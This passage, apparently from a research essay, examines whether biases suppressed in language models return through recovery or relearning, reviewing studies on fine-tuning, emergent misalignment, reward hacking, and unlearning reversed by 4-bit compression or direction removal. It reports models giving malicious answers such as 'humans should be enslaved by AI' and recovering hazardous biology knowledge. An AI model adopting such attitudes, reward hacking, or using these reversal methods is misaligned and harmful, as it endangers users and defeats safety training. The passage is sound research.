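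The result changed when the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned these groups from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model kept nearly the same pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.93 with its original pattern), while the control's pattern no longer matched it (0.09). So earlier training mattered when the new data didn't mention the groups. But even a few mentions were enough to give the control the same biases as the pretrained model. The experiment therefore supports both explanations, depending on what the fine-tuning data contains.

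The control with random weights had no knowledge of stereotypes and no general knowledge of English, so it cannot show whether the pretrained model had kept an attitude or only an association, such as the one between the word "gay" and its use as an insult online. It also classified toxic comments much less accurately (67% compared with 94%).

Later studies did not settle the dispute, partly because researchers had measured bias in different ways before and after training. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) used the same score at each stage. They gave newer models sentences in which "he" or "she" could refer to either of two occupations, and measured how much the pronoun changed which occupation the model chose. Across 40 occupations, the models' biases when simply predicting text correlated at 0.94 or higher with their biases when prompted to answer a question.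 Biases before and after instruction tuning also correlated strongly, at more than 0.98 for the Mistral and Falcon models.

Such correlations describe the pattern of bias, not its size. If a model's bias towards men is 40 points for surgeons, 20 for lawyers and −20 for nurses, and training halves all three, the correlation between the biases before and after training is still exactly 1. Prompting cut the average bias of Llama 3 70B from 22.0% to 9.9%, though the pattern hardly changed. Sivakumar and colleagues also make no claim about causes. Pretraining and instruction data may contain the same stereotypes.

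In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a set of weight changes that reduced stereotyping in a pretrained model, then applied them to the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The changes reduced stereotyping there too. Liu and colleagues infer that bias becomes fixed during pretraining and persists through fine-tuning. Their result does suggest that the two versions store stereotypes in similar ways, but it doesn't show whether what is stored is knowledge of the stereotypes or endorsement of them.

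### Why attitudes are hard to keep out of a control

An attitude takes much less information to specify than a body of facts. A birth year that could be any of 100 equally likely years takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, to specify, so 1,000 unrelated birth years take about 6,600 bits. Specifying a preference about applicants' age mostly requires its direction (younger or older), which takes one bit, and its rough strength.

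The customer's hiring decisions supply that information quickly. Suppose the firm chose the younger applicant 80% of the time. On average, each decision provides

1 − H(0.8) ≈ 0.28 bits

of evidence that the firm is biased in this way rather than even-handed, where H(0.8) ≈ 0.72 is the uncertainty in a single 80–20 choice. After 36 decisions, an ideal learner that began with even odds would typically have about 10 bits of evidence, or odds of roughly 1,000 to 1. Real models are not ideal learners, but 200 decisions contain far more evidence than the task requires, even for a model with no leftover attitude.

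Attitudes also appear throughout ordinary text. If a filter removes 99% of the relevant passages, a technical fact that appeared in 50 documents will usually remain in one or none, while a prejudice that appeared in a million passages will remain in 10,000. The control in the toxic-comment experiment learned its biases from a few mentions, so 10,000 remaining passages could matter a great deal.

Even a perfect filter would leave facts about society from which a model can infer a stereotype. Sivakumar and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's leanings about men and women in different jobs matched stereotypes drawn from US labour statistics. A model could learn those leanings from employment tables without reading any sexist remarks. The biographies used by Steed and colleagues still contained clues to gender, such as the word "mother", after the pronouns were removed. Removing all such information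 would also remove background knowledge the control needs for a fair comparison.

As a result, a small gap between a suppressed model and a filtered one is ambiguous for attitudes. The suppressed model may have kept nothing that helps the attitude return, or the filtered model may have learned the attitude too. Suppose a small gap has a probability of 0.9 if the rebound is relearning, and 0.5 if it is recovery but the filter leaked. Observing the gap then multiplies the odds of relearning over recovery by 1.8. With a control known to lack the attitude, the probability of a small gap under recovery might be only 0.1, and observing one would multiply the odds by 9.

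## How quickly do models take up attitudes they never had?

Filtering leaves so much prejudice in ordinary text that a control model trained on the filtered text may still have the attitude. Researchers can also teach the same models a comparison attitude they never held, using the same method as for the suppressed one, and count the training steps. If a model needs 40 steps to return to its old prejudice and about 40 to pick up a new one, its past made little difference to how quickly it learned. It is hard to find a comparison attitude that is a fair match.

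### Choosing a comparison attitude

In the hiring example, the developer suppressed a preference for younger applicants. One possible comparison is a familiar stereotype that the developer left alone, such as the idea that people who grew up on farms work hard. The model has read about both many times, so they are about equally familiar. But the model usually leans toward the stereotype already. If it picks the farm-raised applicant 65 times out of 100, it needs only 15 more to reach 80, while the suppressed preference starts at 50 and needs 30 more. This makes the suppressed preference look slow to return, which can hide recovery.

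The developer could also reverse the stereotype and train a copy of the model to prefer older applicants, keeping the applicants, the questions and the form of the answers the same. The reversed preference tends to be too hard to learn for a fair comparison, because it conflicts with everything the model knows about the stereotype. A model that knew the stereotype without endorsing it would also learn to prefer younger applicants faster than it would learn to prefer older ones, so a difference in speed is consistent with relearning as well as recovery.

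Some suppression methods overshoot, which makes the reversed attitude too easy to take up. Liu and colleagues score models on pairs of sentences, where 50 means no preference between the stereotyped sentence and its opposite. An earlier method, BiasEdit, lowered Llama 3 8B's score on stereotypes about professions from 68.4 to 40.3, so the model ended up preferring the opposite sentences. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues' method swaps the two sets of training sentences whenever a score drops below 50. Anyone who uses a reversed stereotype as a comparison should first check that the suppressed model has no preference either way.

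No model has already learned an attitude towards an invented group, such as the residents of a made-up town. Training can still use the same kinds of decision as it does for older workers. But the model has known about older workers since pretraining, whereas it has to learn from scratch who these residents are and what people say about them. This makes the new attitude too hard to learn for a fair comparison, unless every model first reads some descriptions of the group.

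The last option is an unrelated preference of equal difficulty, such as favoring applicants who send a one-page CV over those who send two pages. The developer has to measure the difficulty, and can do so by teaching the preference to never-trained models and making the difference between the CVs more or less obvious until the preference takes as many steps to learn as the age preference. This is the best guide to how easily a model learns any new preference, but it doesn't show how easily a model learns preferences about social groups in particular.

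### Subtracting general trainability

Suppose the developer has found such a preference and counts the steps each model needs before it makes the intended choice 80 times out of 100:

| Model | Age preference | CV preference |
|---|---|---|
| Never-trained control | 100 | 100 |
| Suppressed model | 40 | 90 |

On age, the suppressed model is 60 steps faster than the control. It is also 10 steps faster on CV length, which nobody ever taught it or suppressed in it, so 10 of the 60 steps reflect general trainability. The history of the age preference accounts for the rest:

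(100 − 40) − (100 − 90) = 50

Economists call this calculation a difference in differences. Comparing the two attitudes within the suppressed model, 90 − 40, also gives 50, but only because the control needs the same number of steps for both. If the control needed only 60 steps for the age preference, the calculation would be (60 − 40) − (100 − 90) = 10. Most of the gap within the suppressed model would then be due to the age preference being easier to train into any model.

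The method assumes that general trainability saves the same number of steps on both attitudes, but it might save the same percentage instead. If the CV preference took 200 steps in the control and 180 in the suppressed model, subtraction would attribute 60 − 20 = 40 steps to the history of the age preference. A 10% saving would reduce the age preference from 100 steps to 90 without that history, so 50 steps would be attributed to the history. The two results agree when the control needs the same number of steps for both attitudes, which is the main reason to match them on difficulty.

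Errors in all four measurements also contribute to the error in the result. If each count has an independent standard error of 10 steps, the result has a standard error of 20, so a difference of 50 steps is reasonably good evidence and one of 20 is very weak.

Even if the figure of 50 steps is precise, it is a net effect. Anything left of the attitude and any extra knowledge of the stereotype reduce the number of steps needed, while any resistance that the suppression built up against this particular training increases it. If that resistance added 20 steps, the other two effects together saved 70.

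### How fast does a new belief take hold?

The best measurements of how quickly models learn new beliefs come from synthetic document fine-tuning, a method that Anthropic researchers described in 2025. One model writes thousands of articles, papers and forum posts that treat some claim as true, and another model trains on them as if they were more pretraining text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims this way, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible minor news events to absurd ones, such as a law of gravity in which the force falls with the cube of the distance.

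The models usually began to adopt a claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. For the more plausible claims, 10,000 documents were enough to produce high scores on direct questions, while belief in the most blatant falsehoods kept increasing up to 40,000 documents. The probability the model assigned to a false claim before training explained roughly 60% of the variation in how fully it adopted the claim afterwards.

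The models' answers also reflected plausible claims more consistently than absurd ones. Slocum and colleagues told the models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense. Their answers still mostly matched the implanted claims, except for some of the absurd ones. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

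Claims take hold faster and more firmly when they fit what a model already believes. A stereotype that the model has seen thousands of times probably resembles these plausible claims, so ordinary learning of it should be fast. But part of the pattern arises because the model already half accepts some claims, so its belief in them needs to increase less. Slocum and colleagues implanted only facts, and they list beliefs about values as a question for later work.

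*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives a reason not to overestimate how deep such beliefs go. It describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to score well without doing it properly) as compatible with good behaviour. This belief was meant to keep the model from becoming worse in general when it learned to hack, but the documents did not protect it.

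### Teaching a model to distrust a group

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, came closer to teaching a comparison attitude by giving copies of Qwen3-32B different views of the people who use AI assistants. Starting from the same 1,625 situations, they generated four sets of 12,358 training documents that differed in the motive they attributed to users. For example, in one set a researcher uses AI to review a field so that the public can benefit. In the hostile set, the researcher uses it to mislead funders and harm rival groups. The motives in the other two sets are legitimate self-interest and simply getting the task done.

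The model trained on the hostile set saw bad intentions behind 78% of harmless requests. The original model and those trained on the other sets did so for 2% or less. The distrust also affected how the model played a trust game, in which it chose how much of $10 to send to a partner. The amount sent was tripled, and the partner could return some of it. When the record showed that the partner had returned very little over ten exchanges, the hostile model sent an average of 8 cents if the partner was a person and $7.19 if it was a random device. So the model had become suspicious of people rather than cautious about money in general.

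A small dose of hostile documents was enough to change what the model said it believed. When they made up 1% of the training text and ordinary web text made up the rest, the model endorsed the hostile claims 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. If the full dose was one pass through the whole set, 1% is only about 120 documents. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands, but the models and tests were too different for a direct comparison.

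Behaviour followed the stated beliefs less closely. With no record available, the hostile model sent less to a stranger than the model trained on the kindly documents, but more than the original model. Raising the share of hostile text from 1% to 100% lowered the amount only from $4.38 to $3.51. A researcher who counted steps until the model endorsed the claims might therefore be measuring how fast it learned the documents' content rather than how fast it took up the attitude. Comparison attitudes need the same tests as the suppressed attitude of whether the model uses them.

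How new this attitude was is also debatable. Qwen's earlier training data surely included text about fraudsters, and the documents may have taught it to apply an old idea to a new group. But gloomy text alone was not enough to produce the attitude, since Kumar and colleagues trained other copies on accounts of misfortunes that were nobody's fault, and these copies did not become suspicious of users.

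Earlier studies of real groups also found fast changes. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, fine-tuned models on news sources and found that their stereotypes shifted quickly. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports that GPT-2 became much more hostile to the other side after fine-tuning on partisan social media posts. When sentences praising one's own side or attacking the other were removed from the posts, the bias returned to about its original level or below. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less on questions further from politics, though the training still affected their results on a test of gender bias. These experiments show that models readily absorb attitudes from new text, but not how a model whose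 attitudes had been suppressed would compare.

In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that described reward hacking, without giving examples of it, could increase or decrease a model's reward hacking (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). This complicates the never-trained control in the hiring example, because its training data still includes textbook passages about ageism, which could make the control either more ageist or less.

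Earlier training can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical fine-tuning, but the models ended up with different values because they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A difference between models after retraining can therefore come from the documents they were trained on earlier, even if nobody suppressed anything in either model.

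### Hostile attitudes that the data did not state

A model can also acquire an attitude that its new training data never mentions. In 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. The data contained no opinions about people, yet one of the resulting models produced the statement "humans should be enslaved by AI" (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Betley and his colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

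Wang and colleagues reproduced this broad misalignment by fine-tuning models on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it was malicious or promoted something illegal or unethical. Wrong advice on any of the subjects made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but correct advice did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

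Some of the attitudes that appear are ordinary prejudices. *Alignment Pretraining* includes an answer in which a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice claimed that men have a natural advantage and should hold most decision-making power. The model had been pretrained without most text about AI, but it still had plenty of opportunity to learn sexist claims from the remaining text.

The effect does not always appear. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six small models on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, mixed half and half with ordinary chat. Only one became clearly misaligned, in 18% of its answers, while the rates for the other five were negligible. A comparison attitude should therefore be taught with the same mixture of data as the suppressed one, and in a separate copy of the model, because teaching one attitude may bring in others.

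### A released disposition or a familiar character?

On one reading, emergent misalignment is recovery. Large models are trained on a great deal of hateful text, safety training keeps them from imitating it, and the narrow training weakens that restraint. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues for a similar view. Its evidence is that GPT-4o judged answers from the insecure-code model far more likely to be human-written than answers from the unmodified model.

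The other reading, in which the model changes its estimate of the author it is imitating, is closer to relearning. The model had already learned from novels, films and forums what malicious people are like, and now it takes their point of view as its own.

The two readings imply different things about models without safety training. If safety training had been restraining a hostile disposition, a model without it should be hostile from the start. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that its developers had trained to answer every request. Before narrow training on bad advice, it scored 7% for misalignment, all in a few areas such as advice to suicidal users. Afterward, it was about as misaligned as the safety-trained version given the same training.

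This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the release reading, but a subtler version remains possible, because learning to be an obliging assistant might also restrain hostility. Testing a model fresh from pretraining would avoid that problem. However, such a model continues any text in the manner of whoever seems to be writing, so it is hard to say which attitudes are its own before the narrow training begins.

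Wang and colleagues also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and received only a score for each. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so the model must have supplied most of the hostile character itself. Some models named a character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy" persona. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced the effect to stories about villains and domination in a public text collection, which stood in for the models' undisclosed pretraining data. These results show that the material came from pretraining. This is true on both readings, though the named characters fit the second better.

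Li and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona and depends heavily on the format of the training data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart, since the fine-tuned models played assigned roles more crudely. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict how misaligned its answer to a given question would be afterwards. The model's state before that training therefore matters, but either a leftover disposition or a character the model already knew would explain this result.

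In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models from scratch on artificial puzzles, each with two acceptable answers, and labelled one of the two "misaligned". They varied the share of pretraining examples that gave the misaligned answer from 32.5% to 100%. They then trained every model to give the other answer, and finally retrained it towards the misaligned one on a single kind of puzzle for eight steps, or 128 examples.

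With an easy puzzle, the models then gave the misaligned answer on 15–18% of the other puzzles, regardless of how often they had seen that answer in pretraining. With a hard puzzle, the rate rose from about 7% in the least exposed model to about 15% in the most exposed. Past exposure therefore mattered only when the lesson was hard to learn. An attitude takes little information to specify, so it is probably more like the easy puzzle, and this slightly favours relearning over recovery. But even the least exposed model had seen the misaligned answer in about a third of its examples, so the comparison lacks a control model that was never trained on it.

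The evidence so far favors the character reading, mainly because of the models without safety training. If that reading is right, a model can take up a whole set of attitudes from examples that state none of them, so a suppressed attitude would have to return very fast to stand out from a newly learned one.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have retrained a model on a suppressed bias and used an unrelated attitude as the baseline. The experiment is feasible, since researchers have already pretrained several models with one billion weights each to compare the effects of different amounts of toxic text.

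A good version would start by training ten models of that size on ordinary web text plus neutral reports of what outsiders say about twelve invented groups, for example that the people of one island are careless with money. Five would also be trained on many documents whose writers act on the stereotypes, but only for six of the groups, chosen at random for each model. The other five, controls never trained to hold these attitudes, would instead get documents of the same length that pass no judgement on anyone.

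The random draw tends to even out differences in difficulty between the groups. Teaching the attitudes in pretraining is expensive. Fine-tuning an existing model on documents like those of Kumar and colleagues would cost less, but suppression may remove what a model learns in fine-tuning more easily than what it learns in pretraining, as with the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's experiments.

The researchers would check that the five exposed models act on the six stereotypes, say in 80 out of 100 lending decisions, and treat the other six groups evenly. They would then give all ten models the same even-handed training on all twelve groups until the models favour none of them. They would make a separate copy of each model for each group and retrain it on 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 biased decisions, mixed with ordinary chat. They would train further copies on the reversed stereotypes and on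 a preference for short loan applications over long ones, adjusting that preference until it is as hard for the controls to learn as the stereotypes are.

The main measure is the number of biased decisions a copy must be retrained on before it chooses against the group 80% of the time. Testing on 1,000 new pairs of applicants would keep the standard error to about 1.3 percentage points. The researchers should also test knowledge of the stereotypes before retraining, count refusals, and try decisions unlike the retraining data, such as choosing a business partner.

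If the controls need 100 decisions for every lesson, the explanations predict roughly these numbers for the exposed models:

| Explanation | Short applications | Stereotypes it only read about | Stereotypes it once acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Recovery of particular attitudes | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| Recovery of a general readiness to stereotype | 90 | 40 | 40 |

The last row shows why the unrelated preference is necessary. A researcher who compared only the two sets of stereotypes would find no difference and report relearning. But the exposed models learned the preference for short applications more slowly, which shows that they had kept something, though it applied to stereotypes in general.

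Results like those in the first row would not rule out recovery. The even-handed training has more to undo for the six stereotypes that a model once acted on, so it may build up more resistance to them and cancel a real head start. The researchers could test this by varying the length of that training. If resistance is cancelling a head start, the head start should appear in the models trained for the shortest time and shrink as the training gets longer. If no head start appears at any length, relearning becomes much more likely.

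## What do returns without retraining and the model's internals show?

Retraining a suppressed model can teach it the attitude the researcher is looking for. Some interventions avoid this problem because they contain no examples of the attitude, so an attitude that returns after one of them cannot have been relearned. Researchers have brought back suppressed facts by compressing a model or removing part of its internal activity, and have brought out biased behaviour with prompts alone. Such a return is strong evidence of recovery for facts but weaker evidence for attitudes, because an intervention that teaches nothing can still lead a model to act on a stereotype it had previously only stored as information.

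### Compressing an unlearned model

Developers often store a model's weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. With 4 bits per weight, each weight can take only 16 values. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compressed models that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels, and much of the text came back.

In the paper's example, the largest weight in a group is 200. The values available at 4 bits are 200/8 = 25 apart, and those at 8 bits are 200/128, or about 1.6, apart. If unlearning moves one weight from 30 to 28, both numbers round to 25 at 4 bits and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to 29.7 and 28.1, so most of the change survives. Unlearning methods usually make small changes to avoid harming the rest of the model, so 4-bit compression can undo them.

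The experiment included a control model fine-tuned without the novels. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a model's output matches the real text or the correct answer.

| Model | Continuing passages, full precision | Continuing passages, 4-bit | Answering questions, full precision | Answering questions, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 36.8 |
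| Unlearned with NPO and practice on retained text | 0.4 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 31.9 |
| Never-trained control | 14.3 | 13.6 | 28.9 | 24.1 |

The result for passages is very clear evidence of recovery. Rounding the weights adds no text from the novels, and it did not help the control, so the unlearned model must have kept the passages.

The result for questions is less impressive than it looks. The unlearned model gained 18.5 points, but more than half of that gain only brought it up to the compressed control's score of 24.1. The control could answer some questions without the novels, probably because it had read fan-written pages about the series. (Elsewhere the paper gives the unlearned model's starting score as 27.4, which would make the gain smaller still.)

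Newer methods are harder to undo this way. Zhang and colleagues prevented most of the return by making larger changes to selected parts of the model, though in one case the model also lost general factual knowledge. *KUDA* (2026) and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describe methods whose forgetting also survives 4-bit compression.

Forgetting that survives compression does not prove that the knowledge is gone, because larger changes to the weights may hide it just as well. Xu and colleagues reduced a model's accuracy on forgotten material from 78.9% to zero. Accuracy stayed at 0.03% or below when they compressed the model, rephrased the prompts or put five worked examples in the prompt. It rose to 78.2% when they retrained the model on the forgotten data, which contained the answers.

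### Removing one internal direction

A model's activity at each layer is a list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Some habits correspond roughly to a single direction in this space. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) calculated the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activity on a topic targeted by the unlearning method RMU. When they removed the unlearned model's activity along the direction of that difference, some of the lost knowledge returned.

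The same procedure works on Llama 3 8B. After RMU, the model answers 28% of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology correctly, barely better than guessing. Removing the direction raises this to about 54%, compared with 73% before unlearning. Removing random directions, or a matched control direction, has little effect. A single direction could hardly contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the model must have kept many of them through unlearning. But less usable knowledge returns than the score suggests, because the model's reasoning supported its answer in only 40% of a small sample of newly correct choices.

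Changing one direction can also create a new behaviour. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made models unlearn hazardous knowledge by pushing their internal activity on that material towards a chosen direction. When they chose the direction associated with refusal, Llama 3 8B went from refusing 3.8% of the harmless requests in their test to refusing all of them. With a random direction, it refused 4.8%. A direction associated with positive sentiment made Zephyr 7B misclassify many negative sentences as positive, although the unlearning data had nothing to do with sentiment.

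A random-direction control is therefore necessary but not sufficient when testing an attitude. It shows that the particular direction matters, but not whether changing it released an old bias or created a new one. Random directions can also damage the model's ability to answer. In the same sentiment test, one left Mistral 7B unable to give a valid answer for 93.2% of the positive sentences.

None of these experiments compared a model with a suppressed attitude to a control that had never held it. In the hiring example, the developer could compress both models without showing either a hiring decision. Suppose both models chose the younger applicant 50 times out of 100 before compression, and afterwards the suppressed model does so 74 times and the control 58 times. Compression makes models cruder, and a cruder model may fall back on familiar associations, which would explain the control's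 8-point rise. The suppressed model's rise is 16 points larger, and that difference would be good evidence of recovery.

### When the prompt supplies the attitude

A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so it can only bring out behaviour that the model was already capable of, but that doesn't mean the model held the attitude. The suppressed hiring model will probably reject older applicants if someone tells it to play a manager who thinks older people are hopeless with software. The never-trained control would do the same, because it can also act out the stereotype. In *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), a model gives hiring recommendations as various historical figures would have, and a biased recommendation may simply be a faithful portrayal.

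Giving a model a social identity is less direct but raises a similar problem. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), the behavior of GPT-4o agents differed significantly by assigned identity in 11 of 12 tests. The average gap between groups was 0.549, compared with 0.083 when the researchers asked the model directly. But asking a model to act as a member of a group is close to asking it what such people do, which tests its knowledge of stereotypes.

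Giving a model an identity can also change its behaviour in ways that no obvious stereotype explains. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) reports that telling a model to be Christian cut its accuracy in a card game from 71.2% to 48.5%. A change in behaviour under role-play is therefore not always evidence of an attitude.

### A test of twelve personalities

In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) gave models only a personality, so that the instructions wouldn't supply a prejudice. They told GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as someone high or low in one of six traits, such as agreeableness or "honesty-humility", which combines sincerity, fairness and lack of greed. They compared the models' bias with and without these instructions.

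One test asked questions that the accompanying text did not answer, so the right response was always "unknown". The score was

bias = 100 × share of wrong answers × (2 × share of errors that follow the stereotype − 1)

A model that gets 40% of the questions wrong, with 90% of its errors following the stereotype, scores 100 × 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 32. Without an assigned personality, GPT-4o-mini scored 0 on gender, race and sexual orientation, but 70.0 on physical appearance and 46.7 on social class. When given a personality, it still scored high mainly in categories such as age, appearance and class. Role-play therefore did little to bring back the kinds of bias its training had apparently suppressed best.

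Llama 3.1 8B changed more. When it played someone low in honesty-humility, its average across all categories reached 54.5, and it scored the maximum of 100 on both appearance and class. It had scored 86.7 on appearance without an assigned personality, so at least in that category, the role mostly strengthened a bias that was already visible.

In another test, the models wrote freely about different groups, and Feng and colleagues measured how positive the text was. Giving the models a personality often changed the overall tone, but a small minority of 144 comparisons showed a reliable change in the gap between groups. The last test was the word association task from Bai and colleagues, scored from −1 to 1. The three models averaged 0.98, 1.00 and 0.93 without a personality, and most personalities made no difference.

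Feng and colleagues conclude that personality prompts change a model's surface behavior but not its deeper associations. But all three of their tests measure output, and a model could score 1.00 on the association task just by knowing the stereotypes. Their prompts were short, and they accept that longer descriptions or fine-tuning might have more effect. The study is best read as evidence that a short personality prompt does not reliably bring back suppressed bias.

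Role-play also doesn't clearly show what a model was like just after pretraining. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven pairs of models, each with one version from before later training and one from after, using 57 attributes such as tolerance for risk. The attributes generally pushed answers in the same direction in both versions, but their average effect after training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its earlier size. In OLMo-3, fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. A strong response to a role may therefore be due in good part to training that came after the model first learned the attitude.

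Prompts that assign no role are more useful. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) uses prompts that indicate people's groups only through associated characteristics. Some of the 11 models it tested looked unbiased when the prompt named the groups but showed substantial stereotyping when it did not. The effect was strongest for caste and weakest for gender, the most studied kind of bias. We would expect this pattern if suppression covered only the obvious cases. But a model with no suppressed attitude might also produce it by using common associations to fill gaps in a story, so the suppressed model and the control should get the same prompts.

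### The wrapper account

Looking inside a model could show whether suppression removed an attitude's basis or only blocked it. In an influential paper, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argued that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's abilities intact and adds a thin "wrapper" that controls when the model uses them.

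In one study, researchers used small models and artificial tasks, such as counting how often a letter occurs, so that they knew exactly what pretraining had taught. After fine-tuning seemed to remove an ability, they trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity and found that it still contained the relevant information. They could also revive an ability by deleting a few of the network's units. They used some correct answers to the old task to choose which units to delete, but so few deletions could hardly have supplied the whole skill.

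One set of models learned to write children's stories, and fine-tuning then discouraged plot twists. A control model was pretrained without any stories that had twists. With retraining, the first set returned to writing twists faster than the control learned to write them.

An attitude may not have a mechanism of its own, as skills like counting letters and writing plot twists do. According to the wrapper account, suppression leaves most of what was there before in place. In a model that stopped preferring younger applicants, what remains could be the preference itself or just the knowledge that people hold it.

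### Toxic components after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to an attitude in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They compared GPT-2 before and after preference training that made it less toxic. They found units that push the model towards toxic words. The training hardly changed these units, but it shifted the activity reaching them, so they switched on less often. When the researchers made seven of them easier to switch on, the model became about as toxic as it had been before training.

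Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) disputed part of this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* Across four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, they found that preference training left the toxic units in place, but that bypassing them by lowering their activity accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the effect. The rest came from small shifts in a very large number of units, some of which now pushed less towards toxicity while others pushed harder against it.

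Both studies support the idea that preference training hides toxicity without removing its basis, but they do not show that this basis is an attitude. A model needs some representation of insults to recognise them, so a control model whose training data covered insults only in textbooks might have similar units. Making those units easier to switch on could make the control toxic too. Neither study included such a control, so the return of toxicity in GPT-2 shows that the model kept the ability to be toxic, but not that it kept the tendency.

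### Persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who found broad misalignment after narrow harmful training, also looked for its cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many features, each responding to a recognisable kind of text. They built it from the pretrained model's activity, then looked for features that became more active after the harmful training.

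In ordinary text, the feature that stood out responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. These interventions show that the feature helps cause the misaligned behaviour.

The feature came from pretraining, so the harmful fine-tuning did not have to build a malicious character from nothing. The feature's presence alone does not show recovery, because GPT-4o would need something like it just to follow a crime novel. Fine-tuning gave the feature more influence over the model's own answers. That would be recovery only if safety training had earlier removed this influence, and the results for GPT-4o without safety training make that less likely.

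Likewise, finding a feature for "older people are bad with computers" in the model before retraining would not show that the model ever used the idea to choose between applicants.

### How far the internal activity has moved

Xu and colleagues tried to predict from a model's internals whether forgetting could be reversed. They gave the original and unlearned models the same texts and recorded the activity at every layer. For each layer, they found the two directions in which the original model's activity varied most, and measured how far the average activity had moved in that plane:

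drift = average over all layers of the distance between the unlearned and original positions

They also compared the overall patterns of activity and how sensitive the predictions were to each weight. The table shows the drift in Yi-6B after 100 successive rounds of unlearning by gradient ascent. The model's original accuracy was 78.9%, and they retrained it on the forgotten data.

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Drift after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | Drift after retraining |
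|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 133.2 | 2.1% | 104.6 |

Accuracy was very low in all three cases before retraining, but drift was more than ten times as large in the one that did not recover.

A researcher can compare drifts only between runs with the same model and method. Qwen3-14B recovered from 48.4% to 77.0% after a drift of 40, while a version of Llama 3 8B went from 20.6% to 43.6% after a drift of only 1.3. With a different unlearning method, that same Llama model had a drift of 2.6 and recovered almost completely.

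Large drift may also be a sign of damage. In the last row of the table, the model had also lost everything it was supposed to keep, and retraining did not bring that back either. The case that Xu and colleagues call seemingly irreversible is more interesting because the model kept most of its other knowledge. Retraining that model on unrelated data barely reduced its drift on the forgotten material, from 26.0 to 24.6.

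However, reversible forgetting is not quite the same as recovery. The fall in drift from 11.5 to 1.4 resembles the return of old weights that Atkins and Murre measured, but a model that starts close to its original state and trains on the original data may end up near that state regardless of what it has kept. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure how a never-trained control's activity changes when it learns the same material.

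### What would count as internal evidence of recovery

In the hiring example, a researcher could begin by finding the components that cause the original model's bias, meaning those whose removal makes it choose evenly. If the retrained model's bias depends on the same components and the retrained control's does not, that favours recovery. The results might look like this, with each number showing how often the model picks the younger applicant out of 100:

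| Components switched off after retraining | Suppressed model | Never-trained control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| Those behind the original model's bias | 56 | 77 |
| The same number chosen at random | 79 | 79 |

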